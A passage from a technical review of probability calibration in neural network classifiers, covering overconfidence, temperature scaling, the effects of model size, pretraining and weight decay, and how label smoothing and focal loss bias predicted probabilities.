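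On new data, some predictions are wrong, and for those a larger logit means a larger loss. Take a network whose confidence is 0.9 on every case, and which is right on all of its training cases but only 90% of new ones. Doubling its logits has these effects:

| | Confidence | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% | 0 |
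| Doubled logits | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 10% | 0.088 |

The doubling looks like an improvement on the training set but makes a calibrated model overconfident on new data. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but training minimizes its average over the training cases, where the network is always right and a confidence close to 1 is justified. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that late in the training of a large network, ECE went to zero on the training set but approached the error rate on the test set.

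Guo and colleagues supported their account with the training curve of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they lowered the learning rate tenfold, and test error and test cross-entropy both dropped at once. Cross-entropy then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. This can happen because correcting two more cases in every hundred lowers cross-entropy by less than the network's growing confidence in the 27 it still gets wrong raises it. They concluded that overfitting in such networks shows up in the probabilities and not in the classification error. The temperature needed to correct the network also rose throughout training, as its predictions became more extreme.

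*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) looked at the same process more closely in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, yet its confidence on some of them was still rising at epoch 350. Test cross-entropy and test ECE both began to climb at epoch 150, when the learning rate fell. The increase in cross-entropy came entirely from misclassified test images, as loss on the correctly classified ones continued to fall.

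*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) gives a proof for a simpler kind of model, linear classifiers whose training cases a flat boundary can separate perfectly. As gradient descent continues, the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the boundary settles into the position that leaves the widest margin between the classes. If that boundary misclassifies even one held-out case, the held-out loss eventually grows logarithmically too, even while the classification error improves. The 2017 training curve shows the same pattern, but the theorem covers neither deep networks nor weight decay.

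Mukhoti and colleagues also gave a less convincing binary example. They trained a two-parameter logistic regression on 4,000 simulated cases after flipping 10% of the labels. When trained with cross-entropy, the model was almost always more than 90% confident in its mistakes. But most of those mistakes must have been cases with flipped labels, and an ideal model would also be about 90% confident in them, since nine in ten neighbouring cases have the other label. High confidence in mistakes is evidence of miscalibration only if the mistakes are more frequent than the confidence implies.

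### What temperature scaling repaired

Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues fitted the temperature on 5,000 held-out images. The method had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks and was close to the best for the other five, so they slightly overstated their results when they wrote that it beat all the others on the image tasks. ECE rose only on the Reuters news collection, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

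More flexible corrections added little or made calibration worse. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and shift for each class. On these networks, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it amounted to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%.

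Rescaling the logits by one number removes most of the calibration error, which suggests that they were too large by roughly the same factor across classes and cases. The proposed mechanism would produce this pattern, since enlarging the last layer's weights scales up all the logits together. Any other cause of uniform scaling would produce it too, so the result doesn't prove the mechanism. It does show that the overconfident network had kept most of the information needed for good probabilities.

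The same pattern appears in cross-entropy, which doesn't rely on bins. Before temperature scaling, the ResNet's test cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 was 1.50, not much better than LeNet's 1.66, even though the ResNet made far fewer errors. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's to 1.04 and left LeNet's at 1.66, so at least 30% of the ResNet's loss was calibration error that adjusting a single number could remove. Comparing the two networks by their uncorrected loss would miss most of the ResNet's improvement over LeNet.

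The binary sentiment task gave a similar result. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, and sampling noise could account for much of the remaining error because the test set had only 1,821 sentences. With two classes, vector and matrix scaling can also shift probabilities toward one class, as Platt scaling does. They ended at 1.84% too, so the network's probabilities were too extreme but not skewed toward either class.

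### Replications

Later researchers trained their own networks and reproduced the overconfidence. Mukhoti and colleagues used some of the same designs, including the 110-layer ResNet and the sentiment network. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, averaged results over five runs of a 32-layer ResNet. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, trained a 50-layer ResNet five times.

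| Data set | Study | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Mukhoti and colleagues | ResNet, 110 layers | 19.05% | 4.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | ResNet, 32 layers | 19.53% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Joo and Chung | ResNet, 50 layers | 13.95% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Mukhoti and colleagues | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.41% | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | ResNet, 32 layers | 6.43% | 0.95% |
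| CIFAR-10 | Joo and Chung | ResNet, 50 layers | 4.06% | – |
| SVHN | Wang and colleagues | ResNet, 32 layers | 3.03% | 0.72% |
| Film reviews, two classes | Mukhoti and colleagues | TreeLSTM | 7.37% | 2.62% |

The uncorrected values are close to those of 2017 on both CIFAR data sets and on the binary task. On SVHN, the ECE is seven times as high, but Wang and colleagues' network misclassified 5% of the test images, compared with 2% in 2017, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by a larger margin. Their CIFAR-100 result also shows that a network with fewer than a hundred layers can be severely overconfident.

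Temperature scaling helped in every case, though not always as much as in 2017. Mukhoti and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-100, and ECE was still between 2.9% and 4.4% after scaling. For the binary sentiment network, the best temperature was 1.8, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.93.

### Disagreement about size

The claim that larger networks are worse calibrated has held up less well. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 convolutional networks, made up of 39,234 designs each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened over the first few increases in network size and then improved as the networks grew further, and width had only a modest effect. On the reduced ImageNet, larger networks were worse calibrated, and ECE rose from 3% to 8%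 as width increased.

Tao and colleagues suggested that earlier studies suffered from survivorship bias, because researchers rarely report on small networks with poor accuracy, some of which are also badly calibrated. Another probable factor is that a network's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its test error. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones had lower ECE, as one would expect if lower error left less room for overconfidence. On harder data, a larger network can fit the training set much better and still make many mistakes on new images, so its confidence can far exceed its accuracy. However, all these networks were narrow, with at most 64 filters per layer, so the study provides little evidence about very large models.

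Networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, depart further from the 2017 pattern. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2022) found that, up to a certain width, wider networks tended to be better calibrated while accuracy stayed nearly constant. ECE eventually fell again in very deep networks. Excess parameters are also not the only source of overconfidence, according to a mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

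### Disagreement about weight decay

Most studies agree that some weight decay helps an overconfident network, but they disagree about how much. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) supports the 2017 result, finding that networks with large weights tended to be less calibrated. Joo and Chung raised the decay rate from 0.0001, a common setting, to 0.001, which improved both test cross-entropy and ECE. Further increases improved calibration but reduced accuracy, and from 0.003 upwards all the weights collapsed to zero.

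Joo and Chung also found that at every weight decay rate that avoided collapse, the logits were still much larger than temperature scaling would have made them. Weight decay is a poor substitute for temperature scaling because it acts on every layer and interferes with learning before it shrinks the logits enough.

Hacklines' *On the overconfidence of modern neural networks*, an account of coursework by two University of Edinburgh students, contradicts the 2017 study more directly. The students' basic network was already well calibrated when trained on a large set of handwritten characters, but less so when trained on only part of it. Too much regularization worsened both accuracy and calibration. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that networks become overconfident when they can fit their training set too easily.

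A result from graph networks suggests why the effect of weight decay on calibration can reverse. These networks are often underconfident, and *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) improved their calibration by reducing weight decay in the last layer, which moves the classes further apart and raises confidence. Changing the decay in all layers worked far less well and lowered accuracy. Weight decay thus appears to lower confidence whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, which improves calibration in the first case and worsens it in the second. Strong enough decay can also make an overconfident network underconfident.

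Even when regularization lowers ECE, it may not give the best probabilities after temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy training with three ways of restraining confidence: softening the training labels, penalizing large logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies confidently. On four data sets, all three methods had much lower ECE than ordinary training before temperature scaling, partly because Wang and colleagues had chosen the strength of each method using the test data. After scaling, the ordinary network had the lower ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's ECE fell from 6.43% to 0.95%, while that of the network trained with softened labels fell only from 2.72% to 2.54%. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a loss of information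 that left the restrained networks less able to distinguish easy cases from hard ones, even though their average confidence matched their average accuracy.

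## The 2021 finding: large pretrained image models are well calibrated

Between 2017 and 2021, the best image classifiers came to rely on pretraining. A pretrained network first learns from a very large collection of images and then trains further on the task of interest, a step called fine-tuning. Some of the new models also did not use convolution, the operation in LeNet and ResNet that slides small filters across an image. Minderer and colleagues found that most of the new models were less overconfident than those of 2017.

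### The models and the measurements

Minderer and colleagues released measurements for 180 models from 16 families, where a family is usually one design in several sizes. Their paper concentrates on eight families:

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |
| BiT | ResNet | Up to 300 million labelled images |
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled collections |
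| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers | 300 million labelled images or more |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images paired with text |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | Labelled and unlabelled images |

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and updates its description of each patch using information from all the others. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers. Every family except CLIP had its final training on ImageNet; CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image.

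The 79 test sets consist of the ordinary ImageNet test set and four kinds of less familiar images. ImageNet-V2 is a new set collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains images that a 50-layer ResNet misclassified. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five severities, which gives 75 sets.

Minderer and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 bins of 400 images each. If a perfectly calibrated model were right 80% of the time in a bin of that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 percentage points between its confidence and its measured accuracy. ECEs between 1% and 2% are therefore partly noise.

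### Results on familiar images

Before recalibration, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks of 2017. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. Most models were still slightly overconfident.

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) report that their smaller ViT misclassified 22.0% of the ImageNet test images and had an ECE of 1.40%. The 152-layer ResNet of 2017 misclassified 22.3% and had an ECE of 5.48%. The error rates are almost equal, so they can't explain the ViT's lower ECE.

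The families differed more clearly after temperature scaling. At a given accuracy, ViT and MLP-Mixer had lower ECE than BiT, which had lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. The results for BiT agreed with those for the ResNets in the 2017 study. One BiT network had an ECE of 1.85% after scaling, compared with 1.86% for the 152-layer ResNet, although the two studies used different numbers of bins. For ResNets, then, most of the change since 2017 was in the overall level of confidence, which a single temperature can correct.

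The ranking of model families was largely the same under the Brier score and cross-entropy. Both depend heavily on accuracy, so Minderer and colleagues also compared each model's score with the score expected from its accuracy.

### What the study found about size

Within most families, larger models were consistently more accurate but had slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models had both higher accuracy and lower ECE. In one comparison, the larger of two ViTs had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller had 19.4% and 1.0%. The largest BiT network, with 37 times as many parameters as the smallest, had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.9 points higher.

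The number of bins affects this trend. Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate BiT models could have either higher or lower ECE, depending on that number. Small bins inflate ECE more for less accurate models, which here are the smaller ones. This bias would tend to hide the size trend, so it is unlikely to have caused it.

These results narrow the 2017 claim that larger networks are worse calibrated, but they don't overturn it. Larger models were still worse calibrated on familiar images, though the effect was small compared with the gain in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reported that uncorrected ECE grew with size, whereas the clearest size trend in 2021 appeared after temperature scaling had removed each model's general overconfidence. Pinto and colleagues found that uncorrected ECE rose from 3.49% for the smallest BiT network to 9.38% for the largest, which is broadly consistent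 with the 2017 finding.

In small networks without pretraining, calibration still depends strongly on size. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 networks from two convolutional families on CIFAR-100, varying only the width within each family and training every configuration five times. In the plain family, ECE rose from 1.3% at 22,000 parameters to 11.0% at 1.2 million, then fell to 8.2% at 4.7 million. In the MobileNetV2 family, it rose from 1.6% at 214,000 parameters to 7.2% at 19.8 million. The best-calibrated network was also the least accurate, at 42%. The rise and fall in the plain family resembles the pattern that Tao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

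Evidence for binary tasks is limited. *SweetDeep* (2025), a study of diabetes screening, reports that making a small network wider or deeper changed its ECE by no more than about one percentage point. The larger versions were also less accurate, so they did not show the trade-off between accuracy and calibration seen in ViT and BiT.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether the small loss of calibration matters when someone acts on the predictions. In their test, a user receives a fixed penalty for rejecting an uncertain prediction, as when a clinic refers a scan to a doctor, and a different penalty for accepting a wrong one. Between the largest and smallest BiT networks, the more accurate one gave a lower total penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of cases. The larger ViT gave a lower total penalty at every setting they tried. The results could differ for other decisions based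 on the probabilities themselves, such as the spam filter's deletion rule.

### Under distribution shift

An earlier study of distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), tested ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. A temperature fitted on undistorted images kept ECE low under mild distortion, but ECE rose sharply under stronger distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium or high distortion, so the benefit of averaging did not come simply from having more parameters.

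Minderer and colleagues also found that calibration worsened with shift, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Under strong corruption, the size trend reversed, and the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. This does not directly contradict the 2019 result on filters, because doubling the width of a ResNet is a small change compared with the range of sizes within BiT.

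Ovadia and colleagues had also found that the recalibration method that worked best on familiar images was often not the best under shift. In the 2021 comparison of model families, however, if no other model beat a model on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, none did on the naturally shifted image sets either.

Pinto and colleagues' figures support only part of the reversal with size. The table gives uncorrected ECE for the smallest and largest models they tested in each of four families. Swin is a transformer with attention restricted to local windows, and ConvNeXt is a 2022 convolutional design that uses features and training methods from transformers. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of ImageNet classes.

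| Test set | BiT | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.5% → 9.4% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 8.4% → 5.5% | 2.9% → 2.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.5% → 15.8% | 4.7% → 5.3% | 4.9% → 3.0% | 2.9% → 4.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 15.5% → 15.3% | 5.2% → 3.1% | 2.2% → 2.1% | 2.6% → 2.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 42.9% → 29.9% | 22.9% → 12.0% | 8.8% → 6.2% | 8.3% → 7.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.9% → 31.5% | 13.0% → 10.7% | 7.8% → 8.7% | 8.9% → 11.2% |

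The larger model in each family had the lower ECE on ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-Sketch it had the higher ECE in every family except ViT. Larger models are therefore not reliably better calibrated under shift, at least without temperature scaling. Size has no consistent effect on familiar images either. Pinto and colleagues wrote that ECE typically falls as models in a family grow, but in their own figures it rises for BiT and ViT.

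A model can also have a low ECE under shift because two errors cancel. Shift usually makes models more overconfident, so a model that was underconfident on familiar images may become better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues saw this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose ECE fell as corruption increased. They traced its underconfidence to label smoothing, which replaces the training labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values. The smaller Swin in the table shows the same pattern. Its ECE was 8.4% on ImageNet but only 2.2% on ImageNet-R, where its accuracy was 25 percentage points lower. It too was probably underconfident on familiar images, a problem Hekler and colleagues later found in many newer models.

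### The amount of pretraining

If large pretraining collections were the reason for the good calibration of 2021, reducing them should make it worse. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on three collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These are the ECEs after temperature scaling:

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
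| BiT, 50 layers | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

The largest collection has about 230 times as many images as the smallest, a ratio the paper rounds up to 300. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on ECE.

The networks in this comparison also differed in how long they were pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues trained more BiT models, varying the amount of data and the number of training steps separately. The amount of data again made little difference, but longer pretraining raised accuracy and worsened calibration. For the larger network, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

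*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 published ImageNet models, reached the opposite conclusion on both points. Its calibration measure combines ECE with a second calibration error and gives much smaller numbers than ECE alone, so they can be compared only within the study. Models trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet had an average error of about 0.0026, compared with about 0.0047 for matching models trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. The improvement was nearly the same for convolutional networks and transformers.

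They compared three versions of one recipe that differed in training time. The average error fell from 0.0048 after 100 passes through the data to 0.0026 after 300, but training for 600 passes didn't reduce it further (0.0030).

Part of the disagreement about data may come from temperature scaling. Hesse and colleagues measured published models without temperature scaling, while the near-constant figures for BiT describe the error left after it. More data could bring a model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy without changing the error that remains after scaling. The disagreement about training time is harder to explain this way, but it may come from differences in training recipes, since Minderer and colleagues varied training time only for BiT.

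### Whether architecture is the cause

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture affects calibration because no change in the size or pretraining of a BiT network gave it ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration, and because the two best families were the ones without convolutions. In the body of the paper, they only "speculate" that architecture plays an important role, but in the abstract they suggest that it is "a major determinant of calibration properties".

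The elimination is incomplete because the families also differed in training recipe, and Minderer and colleagues did not train a convolutional network and a transformer with the same one. They did train the same EfficientNet with different amounts of label smoothing. After temperature scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. A training choice can therefore affect the error that remains after temperature scaling, which is where the families differed most clearly.

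Later comparisons with newer convolutional networks are evidence against a general calibration advantage for transformers. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared a ConvNeXt with a ViT of almost the same size. Both were pretrained on the 21,000-class ImageNet and reached 85.5% accuracy, but the ConvNeXt was better calibrated. ConvNeXt was also better calibrated in most of their comparisons at other sizes. The two models' training recipes differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, but it shows that a convolutional network can be at least as well calibrated as a transformer.

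Calibration also varies widely among transformers. Pinto and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining data and found that, on ImageNet, ViT had the lowest ECEs and Swin had some of the highest, with ConvNeXt in between. Some of the gap between BiT and ViT came from image preprocessing. When Pinto and colleagues changed the preprocessing, the ECE of one 101-layer BiT network fell from 5.10% to 1.16%, below that of either ViT in their main comparison, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.

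Hesse and colleagues averaged over many models to even out such differences. They matched convolutional networks from 2020 or later with transformers of nearly equal size and balanced the training methods between the two groups. Average calibration error was 0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers, a difference that was not statistically significant. They caution that this comparison was less controlled than their others.

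Training many designs with one recipe tests the effect of architecture more directly. The benchmark by Tao and colleagues does this for 6,466 convolutional networks on each of three data sets. The networks differ only in which simple operations, such as a convolution or a shortcut, connect the points inside a repeated block. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 90%, ECE ranged from roughly 4% to 6.5%, so architecture made some difference even with the same training recipe.

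But a design that was well calibrated on one data set was often not well calibrated on another. The ranking of designs by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little relation to the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none to the ranking on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were negatively correlated. Rankings were similarly inconsistent for eleven transformers that Tao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data sets. A low ECE before temperature scaling also did not predict a low ECE afterwards. These results are evidence against treating calibration as a fixed property of a design. They are weaker evidence about the contrast between BiT and ViT, because the convolutional networks in the benchmark are small and closely related.

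Tao and colleagues also looked for wiring patterns in the 20 networks that scored best on a measure combining accuracy with ECE. Most of them tended to have convolutions in certain positions. Accuracy varied far more than ECE across the benchmark, so the patterns may reflect what makes a network accurate more than what makes it calibrated.

Design had a larger effect in the networks of Alnemari and colleagues, which all used the same training recipe. At around 2.5 million parameters, the plain convolutional network had an ECE of 10.2% and MobileNetV2 had 5.3%, although the plain network was more accurate (74% compared with 67%). The plain network's ECE was probably higher because it fits its training images more closely. Its training loss fell much faster with size, and the largest version had an average training cross-entropy of only 0.028 while misclassifying a quarter of the test images.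 In this case, architecture seems to have affected calibration by changing the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

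## The 2025 finding: recent image models are underconfident

Hekler and colleagues wanted to know whether the good calibration of 2021 had lasted. They took six trained ImageNet classifiers from a public library and compared an older group with a newer one:

| Model | Group | Design | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |
| Swin | Older | Transformer | None |
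| ViT | Older | Transformer | Larger ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt | Newer | Convolutional | Larger ImageNet |
| BEiT | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, partly with masked images |
| EVA | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, with masked images |

The larger version of ImageNet has about 21,000 classes. Training with masked images teaches a network to fill in hidden patches and requires no labels.

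The older models were mostly overconfident, as in earlier studies, while the newer ones were underconfident. The newer group was more accurate but had higher ECE. Hekler and colleagues give exact figures for one model from each group:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 76.8%. At that confidence, it would be expected to misclassify about 23 of every 100 images, but it misclassified only 14. Scaling its logits by a single temperature removed more than four-fifths of its ECE, so most of its miscalibration was in the overall level of confidence, as it was for the overconfident ResNets of 2017.

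Hekler and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between accuracy and calibration. But six models are weak evidence for a general trend, and the calibration ranking of the two models in the table reverses after temperature scaling. Results for the same design also vary between studies. Pinto and colleagues had measured ECEs of 2.4% and 2.9% for two ConvNeXts on ImageNet, less than a third of the 2025 figure.

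### Why ECE can fall under distribution shift

Distribution shift can offset a model's initial underconfidence, as it did with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent in 2021. Accuracy usually falls by more than confidence, so as the shift grows, the gap between them closes and the model then becomes overconfident. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that the error has the same sign in every bin so that ECE equals the size of the gap.

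| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Confidence after recalibration | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Mild shift | 76% | 71% | 5% | 81% | 5% |
| Strong shift | 55% | 57% | 2% | 68% | 13% |

Recalibrating the model on familiar images raises its confidence. This corrects its underconfidence on those images, but the lower confidence had also offset the effect of the shift on unfamiliar images, and that offset is lost.

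The real models behaved in much the same way. As the corruptions in ImageNet-C grew stronger, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, it rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. Under strong corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five severity levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, but all the recalibration methods raised ConvNeXt's ECE on the harder ImageNet-A.

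A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model handles unfamiliar images well. Hekler and colleagues' better evidence is that confidence rose relative to accuracy by less in the newer models than in the older ones. After recalibration, the newer models also had lower ECE, even under severe shift.

### Four biomedical tasks

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images:

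| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, benign or malignant | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

On all four tasks, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical scans because it favors local patterns, but they did not test this. Lower error may explain part of the calibration advantage, since it leaves less room for overconfidence. The ultrasound result is also noisy, because even if all 780 images had been used for testing, each of the 15 bins would have held only 52 on average.

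Recalibration worked about as well on the skin lesion task as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three tasks. The study compares models on the two binary tasks by ECE, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these results do not show whether binary medical classifiers are underconfident too.

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin lesion images, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same designs had shown the opposite pattern on ImageNet. They concluded that the ImageNet pattern came from the training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images. But the medical models also started from pretrained weights, so the final stage of training, with its own data and settings, may matter as much as pretraining.

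### Label smoothing

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. They list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible factors and say that separating their effects would require large-scale training experiments.

The leading candidate explanation for this underconfidence is a group of training methods that change the labels or the loss, so that predicting the true probability no longer gives the lowest expected loss.

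Label smoothing is the simplest. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, describe it as mixing each label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With two classes and smoothing s, the label y becomes (1 − s)y + s/2, so 1 becomes 1 − s/2 and 0 becomes s/2. If the true probability of the positive class is q, the average smoothed label is

m = (1 − s)q + s/2

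Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss for a report p is

−m ln p − (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

This is the ordinary expected cross-entropy with m in place of q. Its minimum is therefore at p = m, that is, at

p = (1 − s)q + s/2

With s = 0.1, a common setting, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.941. The best possible network would output only probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. In a binary task, however, underconfidence also exaggerates small risks. A patient with a 2% risk would receive an estimate of 6.8%, and a clinic that referred everyone above 5% would refer almost every patient.

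Label smoothing nevertheless improved calibration in the experiments of 2019, because those networks started out overconfident. Müller and colleagues reported these ECEs:

| Task | Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels, temperature scaling | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet with 56 layers | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

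Smoothing can also make a network underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.32% with ordinary labels and 15.23% with s = 0.05. The best temperature was 1.4 for the first network and 0.7 for the second, so smoothing had replaced overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence.

### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy for each case by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability given to the true class. An exponent γ above zero reduces the weight of cases that the network already fits well. With γ = 2 and two classes, the expected loss is

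−q(1 − p)² ln p − (1 − q)p² ln(1 − p)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

q · [(1 − p)²/p − 2(1 − p) ln p] = (1 − q) · [p²/(1 − p) − 2p ln(1 − p)]

When the true probability q is 0.9, the expected loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.69, where it is 0.088, compared with 0.187 at p = 0.9. Raising p from 0.69 to 0.9 only slightly reduces the loss on positive cases, whose weight is already small, but greatly increases the loss on negative cases.

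These are the best reports under each training method:

| True probability | Cross-entropy or squared error | Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that in binary classification, the prediction that minimizes expected focal loss is underconfident for every γ above zero, except when the predicted probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. This prediction still ranks the more probable class first, so accuracy does not suffer. In multiclass classification, it can also be overconfident.

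Focal loss distorts the probabilities more than label smoothing does, but its distortion is easier to correct. A temperature of about 0.37 turns every value in the focal column back into the true probability, to within rounding. No single temperature does this for label smoothing, which needs about 0.89 when the true probability is 0.70 and 0.60 when it is 0.99.

Focal loss improved calibration on most of the tasks that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. They used an exponent of 5 when the predicted probability of the true class was below 0.2, and 3 otherwise. The table gives some of their ECEs before and after temperature scaling. The first three rows are for a 50-layer ResNet, and the last is for the TreeLSTM sentiment network.

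| Data set | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Label smoothing, s = 0.05 | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35% → 1.35% | 1.82% → 1.08% | 2.96% → 1.67% | 1.55% → 0.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.52% → 3.42% | 6.52% → 3.64% | 7.81% → 4.01% | 4.50% → 2.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% → 5.48% | 4.44% → 4.13% | 15.23% → 6.51% | 1.76% → 1.76% |
| Film reviews, two classes | 7.37% → 2.62% | 9.01% → 2.79% | 4.84% → 4.11% | 9.19% → 1.83% |

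On the binary task, focal loss made the uncorrected ECE worse. The best temperature was 0.7, so the network was underconfident, as the theory predicts. With a fixed exponent of 3, ECE was 16.05% and the best temperature was 0.5.

The good results on images are consistent with the theory. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that, for a single case with a definite label, focal loss is lowest at a probability of 1 for that label, just as cross-entropy is. A network that can memorize its training labels can therefore still become overconfident under focal loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that underconfidence from the loss and overconfidence from overfitting can cancel out.

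Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The focal loss exponent that gave the lowest ECE was 0 for a ResNet with 8 layers, 1 for one with 20 and 2 for one with 110. When they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data, the best exponent was 3. Networks that could overfit more easily needed more underconfidence to offset the overfitting. On the larger SVHN data set, focal loss was not reliably better than cross-entropy, even before recalibration.

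### Mixup

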